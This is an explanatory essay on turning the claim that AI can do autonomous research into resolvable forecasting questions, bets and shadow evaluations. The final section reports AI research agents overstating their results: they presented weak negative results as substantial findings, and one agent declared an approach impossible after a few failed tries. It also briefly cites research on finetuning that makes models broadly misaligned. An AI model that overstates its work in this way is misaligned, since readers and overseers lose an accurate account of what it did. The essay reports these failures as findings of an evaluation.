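# How to test, within one to two years, whether AI can do open-ended research without human input

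## What is being tested, and what makes such a question resolvable?

AI systems can already search the literature, write code, run experiments and prove theorems, and in a few cases they have taken a research problem from statement to solution with very little help. Some researchers and forecasters expect AI to do serious, open-ended intellectual work without human input by the end of 2027 or 2028, while others expect that people will still choose the problems, redirect the work and judge the results.

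The claim that AI can do open-ended research without human input has no test as it stands, so neither side can be shown to be right. Forecasters make such claims testable by *operationalisation*, which means choosing observable conditions to stand for the vague claim. They write these conditions down as *resolution criteria*, the rules by which a question ends YES or NO. A *resolver*, which may be a person, a panel, a publication or a measurement, applies the rules. For AI research, forecasters can draw on judged bets, open mathematical problems, *shadow evaluations*, *time horizons* and questions about *recursive self-improvement*. In a shadow evaluation, an AI agent gets the question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade what it produces. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate.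 Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems improve the AI systems that follow them. All of these have conditions, criteria and a resolver, and many of the ways they fail have little to do with AI.

### Serious, open-ended, without human input

Each term in the claim can be interpreted more or less strictly. For "serious", one available scale comes from mathematics. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper on its research agent Aletheia, grades results from 0 to 4. Level 0 covers student exercises and olympiad problems, and level 1 covers new results too slight for a professional paper. Level 2 is anything publishable in a journal in good standing, level 3 is work for the five leading general journals, and level 4 is a once-in-a-generation landmark such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Level 2 is deliberately very broad and includes most of what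 professional mathematicians write, from the very minor to the extremely influential. Two forecasters may both say "serious" when one means a minor journal article and the other means a top-five paper, and AI could produce the minor article years earlier.

A task is *open-ended* when the worker must decide what to try, what evidence would answer the question and when the result is good enough. A *verifiable task*, by contrast, is one whose success a program, a proof checker or a fixed metric can score. There are degrees in between. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, sets out six levels of scientific autonomy, from 0 to 5. At level 3, a system selects and runs experiments, but people have fixed the question and the permissible actions. At level 4, it formulates subsidiary questions within a broad domain that people have chosen. It picks out important problems and invents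 its own concepts and methods only at level 5. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an open AI model, likewise draws the line between the top two levels of its own scale where the AI starts to set the research objectives.

"Picks its own problems" has more than one meaning. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) allows for a separate strand of AI mathematics that people may already know or find dull, and for a system that starts from basic foundations alone and rediscovers what mathematicians have already proved. Both would be autonomous discovery of a kind, but hardly anyone who bets on AI research has either in mind.

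"Without human input" needs the most care. An *intervention* is any human contribution after the handover of the task, and a question writer can draw the line in at least three places:

- No contact at all. The agent gets the task and nobody speaks to it until it hands in a result.
- Approvals only. People may permit or refuse a step, but they add no ideas. *ZGCM-1* describes a level like this, where AI manages routine work and consequential decisions wait for a human.
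- A few short instructions. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide for mathematics and machine learning, describes an agent that runs experiments alone while the researcher periodically reads its report and adjusts the priorities.

The guide calls that last arrangement its highest degree of autonomy and includes human corrections as an integral part of it. An agent at the top of the guide's scale would therefore fail a test that allows no human contact.

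Whether one of Aletheia's results counts as autonomous research depends on how much human contact the criteria allow. A mathematician asked the agent to compute certain constants in arithmetic geometry for one family of groups. The answer was fully correct, so he asked for a second family, and then for a third. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* classes the resulting paper as essentially autonomous and of publication grade, with human work limited to posing the questions and writing the exposition. The result would count if the criteria permit a few short instructions, but if they forbid all contact, a strict resolver could reject it because of the two follow-up prompts, even though neither contained any helpful mathematics.

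People can also enter a project at different stages. In *From Formulation to Articulation*, Tian and Narayanan (2026) distinguish formulating the problem, searching for a solution, verifying it and writing it up, and they want publications to disclose AI's role at each stage. Human input is hardest to define during verification. In the five-level scheme of *AutoResearch AI* (2026), AI leads the research only once it can produce credible results without routine step-by-step human checking. Grading the finished work does not count as intervention, but a researcher who reads twenty drafts and submits the one that holds up has done a good part of the research, even if she gave the agent no instructions.

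King wants autonomy reported separately from capability, reliability and significance, because a system confined to a fixed question may make an important discovery, while a fully self-directed one may produce trivial or wrong work. This separation seems right. Combining five grades of significance with King's three upper levels of autonomy and three limits on human contact gives 45 different claims, all of which fit the sentence "AI can do open-ended research without human input."

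### How a forecasting question and a prediction market work

A yes-or-no question on the forecasting platform Metaculus consists of a title, background and resolution criteria. Forecasters enter probabilities and may revise them until the question closes. The site combines the forecasts into a median that gives more weight to recent ones, and it scores each forecaster once the answer is known. One common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for YES, 0 for NO). Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the answer is YES and 0.49 if it is NO.

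Some questions end without an answer. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened. It annuls a question when the facts are clear but the criteria don't cover them, or when events have made one of the question's assumptions false. Neither outcome counts towards anyone's score.

A prediction market gets its probabilities from trades. A contract typically pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so anyone who thinks the event is more than 40% likely has a reason to buy at 40 cents, and the price serves as the crowd's probability. The head of the forecasting company FutureSearch analyzed the two largest real-money markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, in Asterisk (2026). He found that heavier trading went with better accuracy in markets that lasted 90 days or more, but he found no significant link in shorter ones. He considers the markets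 about AI too low in quality to inform anyone's decision. Kalshi's weekly markets on the best AI, for instance, rely on Arena, a ranking based on votes rather than scored tasks. A market's price estimates only the probability that the contract's criteria will be met, however much money is traded.

The platforms also differ in who decides how a question resolves. According to *Mantic Monday*, Astral Codex Ten's column on prediction markets, a Kalshi staff member decides whether events satisfy the criteria. Polymarket leaves the decision to holders of a cryptocurrency, who stake their coins on an answer; voters on the losing side forfeit their stake to the winners. On the play-money site Manifold, people who write questions have wide autonomy over their own markets, and others may step in only when site rules allow it.

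### The parts of a resolvable question

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a test from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could look into the future and say definitively whether its conditions came about. One of the guide's examples of a question that would be hard to answer definitively is whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its creators did not supply. "Will AI do research on its own?" has the same problem. A question about AI research needs at least nine parts to pass the test.

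| Part | What the criteria must fix | What happens if they leave it open |
|---|---|---|
| System | A named model with its software, or any AI system at all | A poor set-up fails where a better one would succeed |
| Task | The research question, or the method of drawing one, and the material that comes with it | Whoever prepares the task does the hard part |
| Quality bar | How good the result must be, and by whose standard | A correct but trivial result counts |
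| Limit on interventions | Permissible human contributions, stage by stage, and a log of them | Each side counts help differently |
| Budget | Money, computing power, time and number of attempts | Enough attempts will buy a lucky success |
| Source of evidence | Where the proof of the event will appear | A press release is all there is |
| Resolver | Who decides, and who steps in if they cannot | The bettors argue it out among themselves |
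| Deadline | Start date, end date and time zone | Old results count, or late ones do |
| Rule for missing evidence | NO, annulment or a later decision | Silence passes for failure |

Question writers often specify the system too loosely. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports an attempt to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a known result in algebraic geometry. GPT-6 Astra found nothing, even with expert guidance. Pharos, a system built around the same model, produced a new proof on its own in 20 hours. The comparison comes from a table of results selected by Pharos's developers, so it is poor evidence of how often the two differ this much. But it shows that "Can GPT-6 Astra do this?" is an incomplete question, because the answer depends on the *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions.

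The source of evidence must also match the claim. A proof checker can certify that a proof follows from its stated assumptions, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that novelty, significance and the extent of human contribution all need separate evidence, and most people are betting on those properties. Metaculus asks its moderators to check whether forecasters care about the named source or about the truth it is supposed to report. Unless the question's author says otherwise, Metaculus assumes they care about the truth. If a question names an AI company's announcement as its source, the announcement could easily differ from the truth.

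Metaculus also generally rejects questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the question is important enough to justify it. Nobody can judge in 15 minutes whether a piece of research is sound, new and worth having. Metaculus appoints a Resolution Council for its most important questions, consisting of one or more named people with authority to decide. Questions about AI research will usually need a similar arrangement.

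Leaving out the resolver only postpones the problem. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for under $100. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear how "regularly sells" and "restaurant" applied, and the parties had to bring in an arbiter to settle the terms. The same difficulty can arise with "research" and "autonomous", which are much vaguer than "restaurant".

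### Once, mostly, or at a stated rate

An *existence question* is about whether AI has done a thing at least once. For example, a reader of Astral Codex Ten proposed asking whether a paper written largely or entirely by AI will pass peer review and appear in a journal in the top quarter of a standard ranking. Existence questions are easy to resolve when the answer is YES, since one case is enough, but for the same reason they are easy to satisfy by luck. If an agent has a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Nobody will report the other attempts unless the criteria require a count.

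A *prevalence question* is about whether AI does most of something. For example, will AI agents carry out more than half of the research tasks at a named laboratory in 2028, with humans only giving approvals? The answer depends on how "half" is measured. *ZGCM-1* rates the autonomy of AI in each part of the project it describes. Running experiments and deploying models reached its level 4, where AI works independently within goals that people set. Designing the model's architecture and learning algorithm was at level 2 and never got past level 3. AI might pass the halfway mark fairly soon if we count tasks or hours, but it might not come close if we weight tasks by how much they shape the result.

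A *reliability question* is about whether AI succeeds at a stated rate on a defined set of tasks. An example is whether an agent will solve at least half of 50 open problems that a panel draws in advance. DeepMind's trial of Aletheia on the open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős shows how much the rate depends on what counts as a success and which problems are included. The team started with 700 problems and ended with 200 answers that human graders could mark as correct or incorrect. Of these, 63 (31.5%) were technically correct under some reading of the problem, but only 13 (6.5%) answered the question that Erdős evidently meant. Those 13 are less than 2% of the original 700 problems. An existence question about this trial could resolve YES, while a reliability question with almost any reasonable threshold would resolve NO.

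### False YES and false NO

A *false YES* is a question that resolves YES although the capability is absent, and a *false NO* is one that resolves NO although it is present. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* gives examples of both from AI forecasting, under other names. A question about the nationalisation of an AI laboratory would technically resolve YES if the US government nationalised Ford to secure car production, because Ford has a self-driving research division. A question about superhuman play at the video game Angry Birds risked a false NO because it depended mostly on whether any competent team would enter the yearly competition. If none did, the question would stay unresolved or resolve NO, however capable AI had become.

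A worked case shows what these errors do to the value of an answer. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds that AI has the capability in question. If the capability is present, the question resolves YES 70% of the time. If it is absent, the question still resolves YES 10% of the time. Then:

- The probability of a YES is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40.
- After a YES, the probability that the capability is present is 0.35 / 0.40 = 87.5%.
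- After a NO, it is 0.15 / 0.60 = 25%.

So after a NO, there is still a one in four chance that the capability is present and the sceptics are wrong. The error rates also affect how to read a market price. If traders agree on those two rates and believe with probability p that the capability is present, the price should be 0.1 + 0.6p, which always lies between 10% and 70%. A price of 60% would then mean that traders are about 83% sure of the capability, so it would be a mistake to quote 60% as the probability of autonomous research.

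Looser wording makes both a YES and a NO less informative. If the question resolves YES 30% of the time when the capability is absent, and everything else is unchanged, a YES raises belief only to 70% and a NO lowers it only to 30%. Extremely strict wording makes a NO nearly uninformative. If the criteria forbid all human contact and demand a major result, the question might resolve YES 20% of the time when the capability is present and 1% of the time when it is absent. A YES would then raise belief from 50% to about 95%, but it would come only about one time in ten. The far more likely NO would lower belief only to about 45%.

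### How wording defeats forecasters

Traders call the victim of a false YES or a false NO a "rulescuck". Astral Codex Ten defines this as someone whose bet was otherwise prescient but who lost it on a technicality in the resolution criteria. The column's cases are about politics and show business, but each has a fairly exact counterpart in AI research.

The most notorious case was about whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit. Traders bet over $100 million on it. He wore a jacket that might or might not have counted as a suit. Most news organisations avoided the word at first but later began to use it, and Polymarket's voters switched sides several times before settling on NO. The word "autonomous" is similarly open to interpretation. In another case, US forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president. Polymarket ruled that this was not an invasion because its criteria required an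 offensive intended to establish control over territory, though anyone who had read only the market's headline would have expected a YES.

A Kalshi market on the size of the Oscars audience failed because of timing. Its criteria relied on figures published by a major news source. The New York Times published numbers within minutes and higher ones the next day, and Kalshi used the first set. Announcements of mathematical discoveries can also be corrected later. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* lists four Erdős problems for which people announced novel AI-assisted solutions, then learned that each problem already had a solution in the literature. A question that resolved on the announcement would have wrongly resolved YES each time.

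In two further cases, the problem lay with the people who controlled the evidence or the vote. A market on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad relied on a respected institute's maps. Hours before the deadline, the map falsely showed the town under Russian control. Polymarket resolved the market YES, and the institute disowned the change and fired a member of staff. Whoever writes an AI company's announcements would have similar power over a question that relied on them alone. In a market on a mineral deal between Ukraine and the United States, holders of YES pushed for a vote while Polymarket's employees were out of the office, and won it based on an agreement that had fallen through. Astral Codex Ten counts this as the only real breakdown of the voting system among its cases and attributes most of the others to honest ambiguity. It also notes that Polymarket resolves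 about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi closer to five thousand, so a handful of scandals is no surprise.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports how often AI agents disagree about the answers to forecasting questions, even after the questions have been screened for ambiguity. AI agents wrote the questions from news articles and company analyses, and other agents checked each draft for ambiguity and for whether an agent could resolve it. The system kept 1,499 of 14,073 drafts. The kept questions all had deadlines by the end of 2025, and the system resolved them in January 2026. Three agents running on the same model researched each answer separately, and they failed to agree on 131 questions (8.7%). Two of the three had identical instructions, and those two disagreed with each other on 70 questions.

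An expert forecaster then resolved a random 100 of the questions by hand and concluded that three should be annulled. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the sources named in the criteria for the other two did not publish the required figure. The automated resolver had identified only one of the three, and it had given wrong answers to two other questions. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 3.9% of their questions need annulment, compared with a historical rate of roughly 8% on Metaculus.

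The comparison makes FutureSearch's system look a little better than the evidence supports, because FutureSearch employees were grading their own product and the interval around the 3.9% (1.1% to 8.4%) includes the Metaculus figure. The conditions were also easy, which matters more for AI research. The questions ran for less than three months, none of the twelve topic groups was about AI research, and the human resolver needed 13 minutes on average. Metaculus warns that good questions are harder to write over longer time horizons. A two-year question about the quality and independence of research is probably more likely to be annulled or disputed than either figure suggests, though nobody seems to have measured this.

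Resolving a question NO often requires establishing that an event did not happen, and a web search that finds nothing is only sometimes good evidence of that. It is enough to rule out an American attack on Greenland, which would be reported everywhere. It was not enough for a question about new entries on an official US sanctions list, which the agents got wrong, and it would not be enough for an experiment inside a company that did not want to publish.

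More precision is the obvious remedy, but it has limits. In a LessWrong discussion, *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, one participant thinks the average Manifold market is far too vague, but says many people would stop writing questions if they had to be as precise as Metaculus. The participant adds that even on Metaculus, a question sometimes resolves on a technicality against what most people regard as the plain answer.

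### What a window of 12 to 24 months does

A short deadline lets forecasters learn who was right while it still matters, but AI models change several times even within one to two years. The agent in DeepMind's Erdős trial ran on a base model from November 2025, and by January 2026 the team had one that it considered substantially stronger. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro was among the best public models on a set of research-level mathematics problems; before the end of the year, mathematicians were reporting results with GPT-6 Astra. A question that names one of today's models will therefore be about an obsolete product when it resolves. Allowing any AI system avoids this problem, but the question writer then has to choose the difficulty of the task without knowing what systems will attempt it. The task itself can also become outdated, because a system with internet access can look up a solution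 once it is online. A task published in 2026 may therefore no longer test research ability by 2028.

Evidence of what AI models can do lags behind the models themselves. Peer review in mathematics, for example, typically takes more than a year. If a question opens in October 2026, closes on 31 December 2027 and requires acceptance by a mathematics journal, an AI system would have to finish the work within about three months of the opening for it to have a fair chance of counting. After that, the outcome depends mostly on how fast referees read, and a false NO becomes likely even if AI produces excellent mathematics throughout 2027. Bosse and colleagues warned their question-writing agents about this problem, instructing them that conclusive data often appear only after somebody has to decide.

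The criteria can set one deadline for the work and a later one for the evidence. For example, an agent might have to finish by 31 December 2027, with evidence accepted if it is public by the following summer. Metaculus also allows a question to be resolved on first reports and resolved again if the final results disagree. Its example is elections, where corrections are rare and come quickly. With AI-generated proofs, however, someone can discover at any time that the problem had already been solved.

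## Can a panel of judges settle whether research was done without human input?

Geby Jaff, founder of Archivara, has bet $1,000 that AI agents will soon do most of the work behind the leading papers in AI research. Jaff's opponent published the terms as a play-money market on Manifold, *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* Three judges will review the top 20 AI research papers published in December 2026 and decide which ones qualify. A paper qualifies if a person gave an agent one high-level goal and the agent carried out the whole project, from literature review to write-up, while the person stepped in only to "approve, reject, or minimally redirect". The market resolves YES if at least 10 of the 20 papers qualify.

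As a rule of thumb, the criteria also say judges should check whether everything the person contributed would fit into fewer than 10 short instructions. In the YES example, a researcher tells an agent to investigate how a certain type of model improves with size on coding tasks, then walks away. Hours later the agent returns with results and a draft. The researcher tells it to try maths too, and it does so. In the NO example, the researcher rewrites prompts every few minutes, catches errors and redesigns experiments. That paper fails even if the agent did 80% of the typing.

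This is a more serious attempt to define autonomy than most questions include, and the two examples are easy to tell apart. But the rest of the wording causes problems, as do the many projects that fall between the examples.

### The date, the papers and the judges

The title gives the date as 1 June 2027, but only research published by the end of 2026 counts. The five months in between presumably give the judges time to work. A trader who reads only the title could correctly predict a breakthrough in spring 2027 and still lose.

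Some of the research may have been done well before December. NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, usually takes submissions in May and meets in December. If its papers count as published in December, the judges could be assessing how people worked in the spring of 2026. Preprints would describe more recent work, since researchers can post them as soon as they finish. The criteria don't specify which kind of publication counts.

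They also don't say how to find the "top 20". Papers only a few months old have few citations. Attention on social media would favour famous laboratories, and perhaps also papers that people share because an AI wrote them. A panel of experts might prefer deep theoretical work, where people may still do most of the thinking. Each method is defensible but could produce a different answer from the same month of research, so whoever draws up the list has about as much influence as the judges.

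In March 2026, the market page named one judge, by username, and listed the other two as undecided. The market's creator holds the NO side of the bet, trades in the market and will resolve it, but has promised to follow the judges' votes. A settled panel would largely remove this disclosed conflict of interest. But the criteria don't specify what happens if no agreement is reached on the other two judges, or whether two votes out of three are enough to pass a paper.

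### How much fits into nine instructions

The number of instructions a person gives is a poor measure of the ideas they contribute. One example goal in the criteria is "Can narrow finetuning produce broadly misaligned LLMs?" That is, can further training on one narrow task make a language model behave badly in general? Anyone who asks this already suspects a connection that other researchers may never have thought to test. The person has supplied the central idea in a single line, even though the agent still has plenty of work to do.

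Short replies can also greatly change a project's direction. Suppose the goal is the first instruction, and the agent then stops at eight checkpoints and offers four ways to proceed at each. The researcher can then choose among 4⁸, or 65,536, possible projects while staying within the limit. One judge could reasonably call this minimal redirection, while another could say the researcher made the scientific decisions, which is grounds for a NO under the criteria.

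The judges can't simply count messages, because the rule is also about whether the person's contribution *could* be condensed into so few instructions. Hindsight makes this hard to judge, since most finished projects look simpler than they were. A researcher may need forty messages to discover that an experiment requires a different control group, but once she knows, she can say so in one sentence.

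A count of instructions may leave out approvals and rejections, so a researcher could publish the best of 50 results and still report a single instruction. It also leaves out work done before the project starts, when someone may have spent months writing the agent's standing instructions and tools.

### Capability and adoption

Jaff's market is about how many leading papers people produce in this way, and AI could be able to do the work long before half of them qualify. Suppose the 20 papers are a random draw from a large pool. If 40% of the pool qualifies, the sample will include at least 10 qualifying papers about 24% of the time. That chance rises to about 59% if 50% of the pool qualifies, and to about 87% if 60% does. The figure for 50% is above one half because exactly 10 papers is enough for a YES. If the criteria required 11, which would fit the word "mostly" in the title better, that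 figure would drop to about 41%.

The real sample would be less predictable than this. Several of the top papers might come from one laboratory with one way of working, so they would tend to pass or fail together. The top 20 are also unusual by definition, so agents might write most of the AI papers that appear in December without writing any of the top 20.

More importantly, the market measures what researchers choose to do. They might keep steering agents that no longer need it because steering still improves the paper a little, because their employer requires it or because they like doing research. An agent that first became good enough in November would also have had almost no time to show up in December's papers. In all these cases, the market would resolve NO even though agents could already do the work. A YES would be much more informative, because if researchers really had handed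 over the work for half the best papers, it would be hard to maintain that agents couldn't do it. Traders put the chance at 11% in March 2026, and a good part of the remaining 89% could reflect slow adoption rather than doubts about AI.

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, announced a bet that does not depend on adoption. They bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus donates $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. Otherwise, Brundage donates $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks. Both have pledged to donate their money whatever the outcome, so the winner chooses where all $22,000 goes.

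The two men will choose the judges together and give them broad discretion to rule on whether each task is technically feasible at modest cost. The suggested guideline is about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. A task can count even if nobody has built a system for it, which removes one cause of a false NO, but judges may then have to decide whether AI could have done something it never did. For a legal brief, they could commission a trial run. But one of the ten tasks is to make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries" with little or no human involvement. If AI has made none by the end of 2027, it's hard to see what would convince a judge that it could have.

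The bet also reveals little about research specifically, because only one of its ten tasks requires a scientific discovery. The others include following the plot of a new film, learning video games, writing bug-free programs and translating existing proofs into a form that a computer can check. Three of the tasks specify little or no human involvement: the discoveries, prize-quality books and prize-quality screenplays. An AI that fails all three can complete at most seven tasks, which isn't enough for Brundage to win, but he could win with the screenplays and no AI-made discovery. He could also lose even if AI had automated science, because it might fail to write prize-quality books and screenplays and fail one other task. The terms don't provide for an interim score, so there is no official count of the tasks AI has completed so far.

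A third test more directly addresses whether research was done without human input. The 2025 State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted that open-ended agents would make a meaningful scientific discovery, from hypothesis to paper. According to the State of AI Report's *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?*, the system must drive the hypothesis, the design or execution of the experiment, the analysis and the paper. People may set the broad domain and provide physical access to a laboratory, but they may not supply the central idea. Unlike Jaff's market, this prediction comes true if a single discovery qualifies.

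The explanation gives an example that falls just short. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting on a method from 1969. Anyone can check the result, but people chose the problem, wrote the program that scored the answers and decided that the result mattered.

The people who made the prediction will grade it themselves, without an outside judge, in the October 2026 edition of their report. Their record gives some reason to trust them, because they marked their 2023 prediction about self-improving agents as a miss. They counted their 2024 prediction as a success after an AI-generated paper passed review for a workshop, but now say that workshop acceptance alone would not prove a meaningful discovery. They still have to decide what "meaningful" means and whether a person supplied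 the central idea behind any candidate discovery.

### The dispute over an enzyme

Such a candidate arrived on 23 September 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its model Claude had made a discovery in biology "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial system that biologists first noticed as an odd repeating pattern in DNA and later adapted for editing genes. Claude had found a different repeating pattern in viruses that infect bacteria.

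In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic, describe choosing to look at reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They then had Claude survey these enzymes across 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. Claude was prompted to find "interesting new examples", according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Some 950 agents worked for 21 hours and picked out 3,500 of the enzymes, which were narrowed to a shortlist of 20. One agent noticed a stretch of DNA repeating beside the gene for an unusual enzyme and filed a report for people to review. Anthropic's scientists then analysed the finding and tested it in the laboratory.

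The search easily meets the standard of Jaff's bet, because it consisted of one short goal followed by 21 hours of work. The whole project probably fails that standard, because people ran the laboratory experiments. The State of AI Report allows people to provide physical access, so its graders could be more lenient.

A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently completed his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished work contained essentially the same finding. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that his group had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. He told elDiarioAR, in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, that Claude had access to his thesis manuscript, the laboratory's shared folders and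 his emails with collaborators. His group had identified the sequences in 2022 and named them "jumbotrons", but had not published the work.

Mestre suggests two explanations. One is that his group's material reached the model through training, which he says he cannot prove. The other, which he finds more plausible but also only suspects, is that Anthropic's scientists brought more prior knowledge and direction to the search than the word "autonomous" implies. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic says it did not train the model on users' transcripts, and that there is no established evidence that the company used his work. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claims only to have recognised the repeating pattern beside it. A third possibility is that the agents and Mestre's Copenhagen group found the same thing independently.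 His group would then have been first, but the claim of autonomy could still be true.

These explanations would affect a bet very differently, but a judge can't tell which is right by counting human instructions. If the idea came through the training data, the count would still be one, and the search would look autonomous even though somebody else had made the discovery. If Anthropic's scientists had guided the search, the count could still be very low, because they could have given much of that guidance before the agents started, by choosing the enzyme, preparing the data or designing the software around the model.

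The best evidence for autonomy comes from records of the agents' sessions. Yoon and colleagues report that these transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats. They also traced this behaviour to signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. If their account is accurate, it is good evidence that an agent, rather than a person, spotted the pattern during that session, and it shows how an agent could have done so without already knowing about jumbotrons. But it doesn't rule out that the training or the preparation steered the agents towards the discovery. Anthropic describes a single team that does everything from training Claude in biology to running the experiments, so outsiders have to rely largely on that team to learn what people contributed.

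Independent scientists emphasised different aspects of the case. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that the agents received a broad direction and had to use their own judgement about what was interesting, which he called a real shift. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists and that the lead author used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for CRISPR gene editing. He thinks agents are very good at grunt work when experts orchestrate it. Both descriptions could be accurate, and judges who held these views could easily vote differently on the same paper.

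A rerun would help the judges more than testimony about the original work. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude Opus 5 analysed a contract laboratory's raw chemical data from a two-sentence prompt. It finished in 23 and 19 minutes, and its purity figure of 96.4% nearly matched the laboratory's 96.33%. The model is generally available, so an outsider with the files and the prompt could repeat the analysis and see how much help the model needs. The enzyme search is harder to repeat fairly because the answer is now public.

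Judges would have less evidence than this for an ordinary AI paper, since few papers come with session transcripts and press investigations. They could feasibly ask all 20 research teams for their logs, but some teams won't have kept any, and others won't want to share them. Suppose five teams provide nothing and the judges count their papers as NO. At least ten of the other 15 must then qualify. If 60% of papers really are autonomous, the chance of a YES falls from about 87% to about 40%. Accepting a team's claim of autonomy without logs would produce errors in the other direction, and a company that sells AI agents has a reason to describe its work as autonomous.

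### What judges do well

Judges are still the best available means of settling much of what people care about in research. A program can establish that a DNA sequence repeats, but biologists have to judge whether the repeat matters. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the enzyme results very interesting but preliminary, because they neither demonstrate gene editing nor explain what the system does. Sudre said that most of the work lies between an interesting pattern and useful knowledge. No existing metric measures how much of that work remains, but an experienced biologist can at least give reasons for an estimate. Peer reviewers make similar judgments, though they assess the paper and not who did the work.

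Judges can also handle cases that nobody foresaw when writing the criteria. Marcus and Brundage originally required AI to convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into checkable form. The mathematician Daniel Litt objected to the structure of this task. The clarified version tests AI on 20 papers from different areas, requires success on all 20, and gives the judges the final say. It still leaves one number blank, the amount of background reading that a proof may require, but a sensible panel can fill it in, whereas an automatic rule could not.

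Litt himself judges another bet, which has a better division of labour than Jaff's. Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, bet him that by March 2030 the best AI models will be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals. The AI may spend $100,000 on computing per paper and gets no detailed mathematical guidance. Clarifications on Manifold add that it must do new research, not just write something that passes for research, and must generally be able to do so repeatedly.

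Litt has a stake in his own verdict, which is a clear weakness, and 2030 is too late for a forecast over one to two years. But the terms set the budget and the limit on human help before the AI starts. If somebody runs the trial under those terms and keeps the record, Litt only has to read the mathematics and judge whether it is good enough, which mathematicians do all the time, rather than work out from a finished paper what people contributed.

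## What happens when AI agents are given an open research question?

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports two shadow evaluations, based on papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet public. The researchers who wrote each paper wrote out its main question for an AI agent, and later graded the agent's answer as if reviewing for a top conference. The agent couldn't look up the answer because nobody had published it, and the graders had already spent months on the same problem.

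### Two questions and two rejections

The first question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about "personas", the stable patterns of behaviour that language models often show. Can researchers break a persona down into separate traits, measure them, and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training? The second question, from the University of Toronto, was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Models like this become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the examples they work from. Without knowing the right answers for the new data, the agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy has dropped but not when the data have changed harmlessly.

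The agents received no hints about promising approaches, but the questions narrowed their search. The persona question required changes to the weights, and the TabPFN question required a method that would work worse, or not at all, on other kinds of model. People had therefore already formulated the problems, so success would have shown that AI can answer a research question but not that it can find one.

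Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each had six days, $3,000 of credit for calls to the model, GPU time for experiments and access to the open web. It could delegate work to subagents and send drafts to AI reviewers. The authors rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
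| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The agents did all the engineering without help, except for one bug in OpenClaw. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. Kirgis et al. had surveyed colleagues beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. Both graders thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The personas agent also surprised its grader by finding that a model trained only on the *style* of misaligned answers did not misbehave more broadly.

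The research went wrong after the first ideas failed. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on data it had altered. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of starting again, it wrote a paper arguing that signals inside the model offer no advantage for this purpose. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because a few failed attempts don't show that something is impossible. The personas agent had set aside 42 hours to explore three methods but settled on one after five.

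Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and identified five recurring failures:

- Poor judgement of what counts as publishable. The agents relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings.
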